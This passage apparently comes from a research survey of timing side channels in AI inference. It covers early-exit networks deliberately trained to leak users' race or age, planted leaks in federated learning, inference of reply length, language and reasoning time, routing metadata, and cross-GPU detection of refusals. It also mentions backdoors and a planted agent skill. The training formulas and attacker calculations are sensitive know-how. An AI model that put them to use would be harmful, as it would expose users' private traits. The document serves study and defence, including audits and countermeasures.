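Batching could hide much more. When a server processes tokens for several users in one run, the run may last until the deepest token is finished. If each token had an independent 70 percent chance of leaving early, a run with one token from each of eight users would end early only about 6 percent of the time. A server could reduce this effect by replacing finished tokens with waiting ones, but each user's timing would still depend on the others. Akinsanya and Brennan avoided the problem by assuming that the server handles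 one image at a time. With a chatbot, the attacker can partly make up for batching because a 300-token answer contains up to 300 exits, while a classified image contains only one.

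## Can a model be trained to leak through its exits?

In an unaltered network, inputs from some groups happen to exit early more often than inputs from others. *Weaponizing the Exit*, by Tian, Wang and colleagues, shows how whoever trains the network can make this difference much larger and choose which group it exposes.

The attacker is a cloud provider that offers both ready-made models and the machines to run them. Customers pick a model for its accuracy and speed, then send it images. Secure hardware or a contract keeps the provider from seeing the images, the network's internal values or its answers, and the provider can't change the program while it runs. But the provider trained the model and can time each request.

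The exposed group can be unrelated to the model's task. In the researchers' example, a model estimates people's ages from photographs, and the provider trains it so that photographs of white men usually leave at one exit. The age estimates stay as good as before, but when a response time matches that exit, the provider can infer that the photograph probably shows a white man.

A cruder attacker could build the leak into the network's design. *An Electromagnetic Covert Channel* (Chen, Tan and Jiang) describes a network that runs a separate yes-or-no model for each class and stops at the first yes, so the device's electromagnetic emissions reveal the answer. A customer who looked at the design might find it suspicious. The network in *Weaponizing the Exit* has an ordinary design and is manipulated only through its weights.

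### Moving one group to one exit

The network stops at the first exit where its highest probability exceeds a threshold, 0.9 in the main experiments. To send the target group to a chosen exit $T$, the provider has to keep that probability below the threshold for targets at every earlier exit and raise it above the threshold at $T$. The provider also has to keep it below the threshold for everyone else at $T$, or they would exit there too and cause false alarms.

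The first technique is selective label smoothing. An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1, which teaches the network to be confident. A smoothed label moves a share $\epsilon$ of this probability to the other classes. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.6$, the correct class gets 0.4 and each of the others about 0.07. A network that learns to match this label still ranks the correct class first, so its answer doesn't change, but its confidence is far below 0.9. At exit $T$, the provider trains with ordinary labels for targets and smoothed labels for everyone else. At earlier exits, it does the reverse.

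The second technique ties the network's uncertainty directly to the property. Let $z$ be 1 for an image with the property and 0 for any other, let $H$ be the entropy of the exit's prediction, and let $\pi$ be the share of targets. The covariance of $H$ and $z$ is then

$$\text{Cov}(H, z) = \pi (1 - \pi) \left( \bar{H}_{\text{targets}} - \bar{H}_{\text{others}} \right)$$

where the bars mark averages. Training at $T$ pushes this number down, which makes the network more certain about targets than about other images. At earlier exits, the provider swaps the two groups. The loss at $T$, the quantity that training reduces, combines both techniques:

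$$L^T = L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda \, \text{Cov}(H, z)$$

The loss for the whole network adds up the losses at all its exits:

$$L = L^T + \sum_{i < T} L^P_i + \sum_{i > T} L^A_i$$

$L^P_i$ is the same loss with the groups swapped, and $L^A_i$ is the ordinary loss for the main task, since most targets have left before those exits. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly training acts on the covariance. In a separate test, values from 1.5 to 2.5 worked well, while much larger ones reduced accuracy on the main task.

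To check that both parts matter, the researchers replaced each in turn with ordinary training. In the test on photographs of faces, removing the special loss from the earlier exits cut the share of white men's photographs that exited at $T$ from 79 percent to less than 1 percent, because nearly all of them exited too soon. Removing the special loss from $T$ itself cut precision from 96 to 46 percent, because many photographs of other people exited there too.

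The provider trains a normal multi-exit network first and adds the manipulation afterwards. When the researchers trained for both goals from the start, the network was less accurate, by 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 points on faces.

### What the provider learns

The main experiments used VGG-16 networks with four to six exits at random positions, and $T$ was always the second-to-last exit. The four tasks were sorting CIFAR-10 images, recognising 50 people in a subset of the VGGFace2 face collection, classifying faces in the UTKFace collection by race, and telling benign from malignant breast tissue in the BreakHis microscope images. Since the CIFAR-10 images have no personal properties, the researchers turned a tenth of them grey or added noise to them.

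| Images | Target property | Share of test images | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Grey | 10.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Speckle noise | 10.0% | 77.9% | 80.3% | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 10.0% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| VGGFace2 | Young man | 13.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| VGGFace2 | White man | 14.5% | 96.4% | 79.5% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
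| VGGFace2 | Black-haired woman | 13.0% | 90.4% | 60.3% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| UTKFace | Child | 16.4% | 97.3% | 61.1% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| UTKFace | Senior | 19.3% | 89.4% | 50.2% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| BreakHis | Adenosis | 6.6% | 43.1% | 53.6% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| BreakHis | Fibroadenoma | 11.4% | 45.2% | 78.2% | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The average F1 score is 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best baseline. One baseline guesses at random, and the other two look for the same properties in the exits of unaltered networks. An attacker who labelled every image a target would average 0.22, so the unaltered networks revealed almost nothing about these properties, and training created nearly all of the leak.

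The VGGFace2 results may overstate how well the attack works on strangers, because the test photographs show the same 50 people as the training photographs. The network could succeed by memorising which of the 50 are white men. UTKFace isn't limited to a fixed group of 50 people, so its results are stronger evidence that the attack would work on the public. Of the UTKFace images that left at the chosen exit, 97 percent showed a child, although 39 percent of the images of children left at other exits.

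On breast tissue, 43 percent of the images that left at the chosen exit showed adenosis, compared with 6.6 percent of all test images. The provider would therefore learn something from the exit, even though more than half of the images that left there were false alarms.

A customer who compared the manipulated network with an unaltered one would have little reason to avoid it. Accuracy on the main task never fell by as much as 1.3 percentage points, and it rose in five of the ten tests. The rise may come from the manipulation stage, which gave the network up to 100 more passes through its training data. An unaltered network with the same extra training might have been more accurate still, so the true loss of accuracy could be larger. Only the breast-tissue networks slowed down much, from 3.17 to 2.62 times the full network's speed for adenosis and from 2.89 to 2.18 for fibroadenoma. The researchers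 think this is because telling kinds of tissue apart is harder than the network's main task, so the manipulation needs more of the network's capacity.

Changing the threshold doesn't remove the leak. Precision stayed above 80 percent at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The provider can also assign separate exits to several groups. One network sent white men, non-white men and non-white women to three different exits, with precision above 83 percent for each group. Customers who take only the main body of the network and train their own exits are still exposed, though less so, with F1 scores above 0.59. The leak then depends on the customer placing at least one exit in the last 40 percent of the layers.

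All these tests used image classifiers, and how well the attack works on text is unknown. *Weaponizing the Exit* lists multi-exit models available for one-click deployment on Hugging Face and Google Cloud, including a small language model.

### Why secure hardware does not close the channel

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Customers can also verify which program the enclave is running. Neither feature prevents the leak, because the manipulated model is the one the customer chose, and the provider can still time the work since it delivers each request to the enclave and collects the reply.

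The researchers ran six-exit networks inside an Intel SGX enclave on an Alibaba cloud server. The exits of VGG-16 took 2.3, 4.5, 6.8, 9.6, 16.2 and 18.4 milliseconds there, and between 0.4 and 2.0 milliseconds on an ordinary graphics chip. From timing, the researchers identified the exit correctly more than 99.8 percent of the time in the enclave and at least 99.2 percent on the graphics chip. The attack was slightly easier in the enclave because slower computation put the exits further apart in time.

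Other jobs on the same machine could add noise to these times. An outside attacker would have to tolerate that noise, but the provider can keep other jobs off the machine.

*FeatureBleed* (2026) describes a timing leak in AI chips that save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the leak, said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended defences in software. Enclaves can also leak through memory access patterns. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that these patterns depend on the input in many machine-learning libraries, and recommends vetting these libraries for side channels as strictly as cryptographic code.

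*Weaponizing the Exit* tests two software defences on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. In the first, an image that the network classifies confidently at an exit leaves there only with probability $p$ and otherwise continues. The second, tested in simulation, adds a random amount of dummy computation after the exit. Both defences reduced the attack's F1 score and slowed the network. The protected program would have to include the defence, since a malicious provider would not apply it.

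A lower F1 score can also understate the remaining risk. If $p$ were 0.5, about half of the targets that now leave at $T$ would go on to the last exit, and recall would fall by about half. But if other images still rarely left at $T$, precision would hardly change, so most of the images the provider flagged would still be targets. A customer who sent several pictures of the same person would also give the provider several chances to detect that person.

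### One dishonest participant

An attacker can plant the leak without controlling the whole training process. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to all participants. Each trains it on private data and returns a change to the weights, and the server averages the changes. Nobody else sees a participant's data, so a dishonest hospital in a medical project could train for a different goal from the other participants. With ten equal participants, averaging shrinks the hospital's change to a tenth of its size, but the hospital can send one ten times as large unless the server limits the size of changes.

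*FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) tested, on three datasets and three adaptive designs, whether a participant could plant a timing leak this way. The resulting models had stronger timing leaks than honestly trained models. Defences that worked against natural leaks did not protect these models adequately, and the loss of accuracy or speed made the models impractical without extensive retraining. So an operator can't assume that a defence that worked on a natural leak will work on a planted one.

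A second attack shows how much participants can influence exits. In *FedSlowdown* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026), one or more participants try to keep images from leaving early. In tests with four designs and two collections of medical images, the attack removed up to 90 to 100 percent of the efficiency gain and made inference take 1.5 to 5 times as long. However, slowing every image reveals nothing private. To plant a privacy leak, a participant has to change where one group exits without changing where the others do, which is more delicate.

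After training, the dishonest participant also has a harder job than the cloud provider. Unless it runs the service, it has to time other people's requests from outside, and any network noise makes those timings less accurate.

### How a buyer could check

A buyer can run the model on labelled images and record how often each group leaves at each exit. One number that summarises the difference between group $g$ and everyone else is

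$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_e \left| P(\text{exit } e \mid g) - P(\text{exit } e \mid \text{not } g) \right|$$

$D$ is 0 when both groups use the exits in the same proportions and 1 when they never share an exit. The table above implies that about 79 percent of white men left at the chosen exit, compared with 0.5 percent of other people, so $D$ was at least 0.79. For comparison, $D$ is 0.29 for the words "on" and "off" in the unaltered speech network that Kannan and colleagues studied. A high value doesn't prove that anyone planted the leak, but it is a privacy problem for the buyer even if no one did.

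The buyer could detect a leak this strong with few images. With 20 photographs of white men and 20 of other people, the buyer would expect about 16 of the first group and none of the second to leave at the chosen exit. Overall exit rates would not reveal the leak, because only about 12 percent of all the photographs left there, which looks unremarkable.

It is hard for a buyer to know which groups to test. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 59,048 possible groups besides the whole population, and the provider can choose any of them. A buyer could instead run a large collection of unlabelled images through the model and look at what the images at each exit have in common. That would expose an exit full of white men even if the buyer had never thought to test for them. It would probably miss a rare property, or one that people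 can't see in an image. If the target were a single person, the buyer might have no photograph of them to test.

*Timing Channels and Efficiency Attacks in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a network's confidence differs between attributes, which a buyer could use alongside exit rates. The measure has the same weakness if the auditor must first name the attributes. The dissertation also proposes a training method that evens out these differences, but the buyer of a finished model can't rely on a dishonest provider to use it.

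Automated testing could cover more cases. The project funded by *CRII*, a US National Science Foundation research grant, includes fuzzing and monitoring for leaks while a model is in use. Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs to look for faults. Monitoring would help with groups that appear among real users but not in the buyer's test images.

*Weaponizing the Exit* suggests two other checks, inspecting the weights and retraining the model on trusted data, but does not test them. Research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a certain trigger, gives reason to doubt that these checks would work. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors and conjectures that no practical test of the weights could detect them. None of the five cleaning methods it tried removed them without making the model unusable. Those backdoors change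 a model's answers, not its exits, so a planted timing leak may be easier to remove.

An audit also applies only to the model the buyer tested. If the buyer adds exits to a network after testing it, the buyer still has to test the exit rates. A federated model needs a new test after each round of training. An enclave does help here, because it can prove that the version in use is the one that passed.

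## What do answer length and thinking time reveal?

An operator can stop the leaks from speculative decoding and early exit by turning those speedups off. Answer length is harder to hide, because any model that generates one token at a time takes longer to produce a longer answer. An observer can estimate a reply's length from only the time between the request and the complete reply, even if the service doesn't stream.

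### From duration to length

In ordinary decoding, every token after the first takes about the same time, so the total time for an answer of $N$ tokens is close to

$$T \approx \text{TTFT} + (N - 1) \times \text{TPOT}$$

The prompt usually adds little. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a single graphics card, *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) reports that writing time grew roughly in line with the number of tokens and typically outweighed the time spent on the prompt. Rearranging the formula gives the observer's estimate:

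$$N \approx 1 + \frac{T - \text{TTFT}}{\text{TPOT}}$$

Suppose a server needs 0.3 seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one. A reply that takes 4.3 seconds then has about 200 tokens, and one that takes 10.3 seconds has about 500. The attacker can measure both times by sending requests to the same service. A 10 percent error in the time per token makes the estimated length wrong by about 10 percent, so the attacker can tell 200 tokens from 500 but not from 210.

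In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) measured the correlation between token count and generation time on four open models that handled one request at a time. It was between 0.987 and 1. Batching and speculative decoding would weaken the correlation.

The observer can usually also see the size of the encrypted reply, which gives its length in bytes. They can estimate its length in tokens from the time it takes, and the two lengths together can reveal the reply's language.

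### Guessing the language of a translation

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives whole tokens to strings that were common in the text used to build it. If most of that text was English, a long English word may be one token while a Korean word breaks into several. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that some languages need up to 13 times as many tokens as English for the same content. Letters also vary in size, with the usual encoding using one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian letter and three for a Hindi letter.

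The attack on translation services uses two features:

$$\text{token density} = \frac{\text{bytes in the reply}}{\text{tokens in the reply}} \qquad \text{length ratio} = \frac{\text{bytes in the reply}}{\text{bytes in the request}}$$

Suppose a service translates a 100-byte English sentence into 120 bytes of either French or Korean, using 30 tokens for the French and 60 for the Korean. The length ratio is 1.2 for both, but the density is 4 bytes per token for French and 2 for Korean. An observer who can't count tokens can divide the bytes by the time instead, because the Korean reply takes about twice as long.

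Zhang and colleagues sent 1,000 sentences per language to each service and fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture to the two features. They then took 50 requests from a simulated user who always translated from English into the same language, fitted another mixture to those, and looked for the closest match among the recorded languages. The user's machine was in Ohio and the server in Oregon, and the researchers subtracted the network round-trip time from each measurement. The table shows the attack's accuracy for some of the languages, using total response time rather than the token count.

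| Target language | Tower | M2M100 | MBart50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Russian | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hindi | – | 100% | 100% |
| Korean | 100% | 60.4% | 77.6% |
| French | 90.7% | 83.4% | 100% |
| German | 63.1% | 44.0% | 58.8% |
| Spanish | 51.8% | 63.5% | 67.8% |
| Italian | 73.4% | 38.7% | 50.3% |
| Portuguese | 72.8% | 75.3% | 34.0% |
| Average of all languages tested | 83.2% | 75.8% | 81.3% |

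Random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time for Tower, which had nine target languages, and 8 percent for the other two models, which had twelve. Exact token counts gave almost the same averages as time, so using time lost very little information.

Several languages with their own scripts are trivial to identify, while related European languages are easily confused. Without Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, the average for M2M100 falls to 59 percent.

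Fifty translations into one language is also a lot to collect. With exact token counts for Tower, accuracy fell from 82.5 percent after 50 requests to 66.3 percent after ten and 48 percent after one. Much of the leak doesn't depend on timing. Either feature alone gave about 70 percent accuracy for Tower, and the length ratio can be calculated from only the sizes of two encrypted messages, so a server that took equally long over every translation would still reveal a good deal.

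The attack seems to generalise to new text. Accuracy for Tower was still 79.1 percent when the simulated user translated proceedings of the European Parliament instead of sentences from the collection the attacker had recorded. Zhang and colleagues also argue that token density could reveal a user's language in tasks other than translation, since it doesn't depend on the request. That seems likely, but they measured it only on translations.

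### When one verdict needs a longer explanation

Many applications use a language model to assign a text to a category and then explain the choice, for instance to suggest a diagnosis and give reasons for it. If the explanations for one category tend to be longer, the response time is a clue to which category the model chose.

Zhang and colleagues studied 12 tasks with two possible answers each. One was to judge whether two arguments were similar, and Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, wrote longer explanations when it decided that they were not. For each task, the attacker sends 200 labelled inputs and fits a threshold for the number of tokens in the reply:

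$$\text{threshold} = \alpha \times \text{input length in bytes} + \beta$$

The input's length matters because longer inputs tend to get longer explanations, whatever the verdict. A reply above the threshold is counted in the wordier category.

Developers often put a few solved examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. When the example explanations were equally long for both categories, the attack was right 63 to 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers then gave one category three-sentence explanations and the other a single sentence. With three examples per category that exaggerated the model's natural tendency to write longer explanations for one category, the average rose to 79.2 percent. Examples that worked against this tendency lowered the average to 55 percent, though on one task they overcorrected and the attack was still right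 75 percent of the time.

How much such a service leaks therefore depends heavily on a detail of the prompt that its developer may never have considered. The attacker doesn't need to know the examples, because their effect shows up in the recorded lengths.

With the exaggerating examples, the attack's average success on five of the tasks ranged from 72.3 percent against a small Llama model to 93.1 percent against GPT-4o mini. Those five tasks may be slightly easier than the rest, since the attack's success against Gemma 2 was 82.9 percent on them and 79.2 percent on all twelve. When the attacker knew only Gemma 2's response time on a local machine, success across all twelve tasks fell by 3.5 points to 75.8 percent. The timing attack also worked on GPT-4o over the internet, with corrections for server load.

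Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the success rate by at most about two points, but the same change badly weakened some fingerprinting attacks on speculative decoding. A different word early in an answer usually has little effect on whether the explanation is one sentence long or three.

Reply length can also help identify the kind of prompt in ordinary chat. The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues achieved 37.1 percent accuracy in identifying which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, using only two measures of the reply's total volume. Guessing would achieve 16.7 percent. Accuracy was higher with the request traffic alone, at 51.7 percent, largely because some kinds of prompt were much longer than others.

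### The wait before a reasoning model answers

A reasoning model writes its hidden thinking one token at a time, like its answer, so $M$ thinking tokens delay the first visible word by about $M \times \text{TPOT}$. At 50 tokens per second, 500 thinking tokens take 10 seconds and 5,000 take 100 seconds. A network delay of a few dozen milliseconds is negligible on that scale. Even if the server ran at half speed for the short case and double speed for the long one, the waits would still differ, at 20 and 50 seconds.

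Real requests cover at least this range. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows one call that used 2,624 hidden tokens, which would take 52 seconds at the same speed. Users can often choose how hard the model thinks, and *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising this setting for one DeepSeek model lengthened its output on competition maths problems from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. Across the runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), thinking made up a median of 94.7 percent of the cost. When thinking takes up such a large share, the time until the complete answer arrives mostly reflects how long the model thought.

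An observer can separate the thinking from the answer only if the server sends nothing while the model thinks. Several providers show users a summary of the reasoning, and streaming that summary would send packets during the thinking phase too. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of encrypted traffic from AI agents, concludes that an observer can't tell the reasoning phase from the answer by traffic alone. The observer would then have only the combined length of the reasoning and the answer.

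Converting seconds to tokens is also imprecise. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), mathematicians estimated the total cost of 131 chatbot responses from their displayed thinking times, which averaged 29 minutes, by assuming 30 tokens per second. They warned that displayed time probably tracks token count only loosely.

Nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers information about a question by timing the thinking phase of a hosted reasoning model. The possibility of such a leak is inferred from two sets of results. Zhang and colleagues showed that duration reveals output length for ordinary models, and other researchers have shown that the length of the thinking depends on the question.

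### Does thinking time show how hard the question was?

The best evidence links answer length and thinking time to a problem's difficulty. In a 2025 study described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problems. The models used more thinking tokens on the problems that took people longer. They used the fewest on arithmetic and the most on puzzles with grids of coloured squares.

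Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the comparison with two open models from OpenAI, on six sets of problems and at three effort settings. Mean token counts for different kinds of problems differed by up to an order of magnitude, and the kinds ranked in the same order at every setting. Token counts also differed between more similar problems, such as sums with and without carrying or sums of two and three numbers. The models used more tokens on average on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

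These are averages over many problems, but an eavesdropper sees one wait at a time. Within a single kind of problem, the average correlation between thinking length and human response time in de Varda's study was 0.57, so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. To see how such scatter affects an attack, suppose that easy questions take a median of 500 thinking tokens and hard ones 5,000, and that individual questions typically vary from the median by a factor of 2.5 either way. If both kinds are equally common and the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve, an observer who guesses "hard" above about 1,600 tokens and "easy" below is right 90 percent of the time. If the medians differ by only a factor of two, the best possible observer is right 65 percent of the time.

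Hard questions also tend to be long, and the observer can already see the size of the request. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for prompt length and found that, for the larger of the two OpenAI models, thinking length still correlated with human response time. The observer would therefore learn something from the wait that they couldn't learn from the size of the request.

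Thinking time also depends on the user's settings. On arithmetic, Hu and Wang found almost no difference in thinking length between low and high effort, while for the DeepSeek model the higher setting multiplied the output by about 2.5. Turning thinking on makes a much larger difference. In tests on engineering problems, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports a rise from dozens of tokens to a few thousand, with some models taking more than ten times as long. A long wait could therefore mean that the question is hard, or only that the user always picks the thorough mode.

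A long wait may be a sign that the answer is wrong. Wang (2026) found in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that models use more tokens on failed attempts than on successful attempts at the same problem.

A question's difficulty does not identify its topic, though. A hard tax question and a hard chemistry question may take equally long, and nobody has shown that thinking time can distinguish them. Thinking time would reveal more in a narrow service where difficulty is itself sensitive, such as a tutoring app, where it could show whether a pupil is struggling with basic sums.

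### Tool calls and automatic model choice

Researchers have measured this leak for tool use. *SkillWatermark* found that a web search produces a pattern of delays in encrypted traffic clearly different from that of a direct answer. In its attack, the attacker plants an altered skill (a package of instructions for an agent) that might add a two-second pause and four searches before the final answer. Someone watching the network can then tell that the user triggered that skill. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) likewise attributes agents' traffic fingerprints to their sequences of steps, including tool calls with distinct delays.

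Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of tasks, from bargaining to contract analysis. They discarded message sizes and kept timing patterns, such as delays, idle periods and the order of requests and replies. These patterns were enough to identify the kind of task 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With message sizes included, accuracy rose to about 86 percent.

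Some services decide for the user how much reasoning a question needs. According to *Exstill*, GPT-5 sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. An observer might be able to tell from the delay which model answered.

*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) measured what such decisions reveal, using 1.7 million real chatbot requests and three open routers, which are programs that choose a model for each request. One router, RouteLLM, chose between a strong and a weak model. When set to send half of ordinary requests to the strong model, it sent medical requests there 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. It sent requests about self-harm or harassment there 19 points less often, and sexual requests 10 points more often.

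If medical and other requests are equally likely, a 31-point gap lets the best guesser tell them apart from one routing decision about 65 percent of the time. Evidence also accumulates over many requests. After 20 decisions, a user who often asked medical questions looked more "medical" than a user who never did in 71 percent of random pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The medical figures are tentative because the AI system that labelled the requests fell short of Chen's own accuracy standard.

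Chen's observer reads the routing decisions from business records, and the study does not cover timing. To get the same information from delays, an observer would first have to infer the chosen model from the traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues did that for ten self-hosted models, but no one has combined this step with Chen's in one attack. The medical result also shows the risk of guessing how a topic is routed, since RouteLLM sent health questions to the less careful model, the opposite of what one might expect.

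### Reading length and refusals from the next GPU

Cloud companies often rent the GPUs in one server to different customers. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that one customer can time another's model from a separate GPU, so an attacker may not need the network.

The GPUs have their own processors and memory, but they exchange data with the server's main memory through a shared memory controller. The attack targets models that keep some of their weights in main memory because the GPU's memory is too small to hold them all. While such a model generates an answer, its GPU keeps sending data back to main memory. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own buffer in main memory and times each read. Reads slow down slightly while the victim's model is generating and speed up again when the answer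 is finished. In one test, the slowdown was about 6 nanoseconds out of 872.

An attacker can estimate the length of an answer from the length of the slow period. The attacker calibrates this relation on one run of the victim's program and applies it to a new run, without sending the victim any requests. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation between estimated and true length was between 0.95 and 0.998.

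Those figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers set the length of each answer themselves, and they counted only runs in which the attacker could tell where one answer ended and the next began, which was six of nine runs on the three larger models. When answers ended naturally, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation dropped to between 0.71 and 0.80. Requests also had to be at least a couple of seconds apart, or their slow periods merged.

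The same measurement can show whether a model refused a request, provided its refusals are shorter than its answers. The results depended on the model:

| Victim model | Accuracy at detecting refusals (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.5% in one run |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 65% and 82% in two runs; a third failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | No better than chance in one run; two failed |
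| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | No signal, since answers and refusals took equally long |

The highest figure matches 42 correct guesses out of 44, so the true accuracy for that model could be from about 85 to 99 percent. Mistral refused only 2 of 22 prompts that violated policy and answered the rest at full length, which left nothing to detect. Llama's refusals took about 90 to 120 seconds less to write than its answers, but the attack still failed because the measurement was too unreliable.

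When the attack works, it reveals that someone else using the same machine asked for something the model treated as forbidden. But it needs an unusual victim that serves requests one at a time and writes steadily to main memory. Song and colleagues also tried the attack on vLLM with an add-on that moves only stored attention data to main memory, in short bursts. They couldn't even tell whether the model was active, including when it handled 48 requests at once. A cloud company can nearly eliminate the signal by giving the two customers GPUs attached to different memory controllers, which cut the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 nanoseconds in a controlled test.

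Refusals by reasoning models might be harder to detect this way. The attacker sees thinking and writing as one slow period, so a model that thinks for a long time before a one-line refusal could take as long as one that answers.

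## How well do these attacks work over real networks and on hosted services?

Network delays, other customers' requests and the way a server bundles its output all distort the timing an eavesdropper records. Many of the attacks described so far avoided some of these problems because the researchers ran the models on their own machines. Over real networks and on commercial services, timing attacks have worked on easy tasks, such as telling two very different requests apart, but have done poorly on harder ones, and timing usually reveals less than packet sizes do.

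### Jitter, server load and merged packets

Distance alone does little to protect the victim. If every packet takes 40 milliseconds to cross the network, the whole answer arrives 40 milliseconds late but the gaps inside it stay the same. Only jitter, the variation in that delay, changes the gaps. Let $g_i$ be the gap before token $i$ when it leaves the server, and $d_i$ the time token $i$ spends on the network. The observer measures

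$$g_i + d_i - d_{i-1}$$

Network jitter can hide which individual tokens were fast, but it hardly affects the average gap between tokens in a long answer. When the observer adds up the gaps, the network delays cancel except for those on the first and last tokens. If those two delays differ by 30 milliseconds in a 300-token answer, the average gap is off by only 0.1 milliseconds.

Some of the jitter arises close to the user. In *SnailLoad*, Gast, Czerny and colleagues repeatedly pinged a Google server over a home internet line and found that the round trip took longer whenever a web page loaded, even on another computer on the same network. Packets queue where the provider's fast network feeds the slower line to the home. An internet provider can avoid this delay by recording the server's packets before they reach the queue, but a neighbour on the victim's Wi-Fi cannot.

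Delays from server load accumulate over a response. If one decoding step takes 10 milliseconds longer because the server is handling more requests, every later token is late as well. Load can also hide a leak in the timing of the first token. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) shows that on a busy server, queueing and batching delays hide the time saved by a shared prompt cache.

When a server puts several tokens in one packet, the observer can't measure the time between them. Two recordings of the same answer may also fail to line up, because the tenth packet may hold the tenth token in one recording and the fourteenth in the other.

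### The cost of averaging

An attacker who can repeat a measurement can average out random noise, as in the attacks on early exits. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two typical delays and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who averages $N$ measurements, and guesses the slower case when the average is above the midpoint, will be wrong at most 5 percent of the time in each direction if

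$$N \geq \left( \frac{2 \times 1.645\,\sigma}{\Delta} \right)^2$$

With 30 milliseconds of noise, detecting a timing difference of 5 milliseconds takes about 390 independent measurements, while detecting a difference of 50 milliseconds takes about 4. One extra iteration of a speculative decoder can easily cause a 50-millisecond delay.

Attackers of ordinary web software have to detect much smaller timing differences. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) cites recent attacks that distinguished delays only 200 microseconds apart, or 1/250 of that iteration. But those attackers can repeat their requests, which an eavesdropper usually can't do.

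The measurements also have to be independent, but requests sent in the same busy minute share much of their delay. If a share $\rho$ of the noise variance is common to all the measurements, the error of the average never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. For noise with $\sigma = 30$ milliseconds and 1 percent of its variance shared, the minimum error is 3 milliseconds. An attacker looking for a 5-millisecond difference can tolerate an error of only about 1.5 milliseconds, so no number of repeats would be enough. The attacker would have to measure the shared delay separately and subtract it.

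### GPT and Claude in 2024

Carlini and Nasr ran the first of these tests on commercial services in 2024, after finding that GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones. The model's January 2024 preview had been only 10 percent faster on easy requests.

They then repeated their two-prompt test with random and ordered numbers. For each model, they trained the classifier on 250 replies to each request and tested it on 500 more. On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tested, the classifier identified the request from packet timing 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

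The attack worked better on each later release of GPT-4, and better on larger models than on smaller ones from the same family. Larger models probably leak more because each step takes longer, so a skipped step is easier to distinguish from the noise. *CacheSolidarity* likewise found larger models more vulnerable to the prompt-cache leak.

The attack was at first right only 60 percent of the time against Claude 3 Opus, because the server sometimes merged several tokens into one packet. Carlini and Nasr then fitted a bell curve to each cluster of packet sizes to count the tokens in each packet and restore their timing. The corrected attack was right every time, but because it used packet sizes as well as timing, it would probably lose much of its accuracy against a server that disguised packet sizes.

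The researchers used an automated browser to test GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website. They requested three-paragraph stories in ten languages and asked each of 40 medical or programming questions 20 times. They used the times and sizes of only the first 400 packets, so that the length of the reply could not reveal the language or question. The bell-curve classifier was right less than 30 percent of the time on these recordings, so they trained a small neural network instead.

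| What the attacker infers | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or programming question | 79% | 82% | 50% |
| Which of ten languages | 49% | 48% | 10% |

These results do not show how much timing contributed. Russian and Chinese were among the languages the attack recognised best, and both need more bytes per character than English, so packet sizes could reveal them even if the packets arrived at perfectly regular intervals. For the topic test, Carlini and Nasr do not state whether the same questions appeared in both training and testing. If so, the network may have recognised repeated answers rather than the topic.

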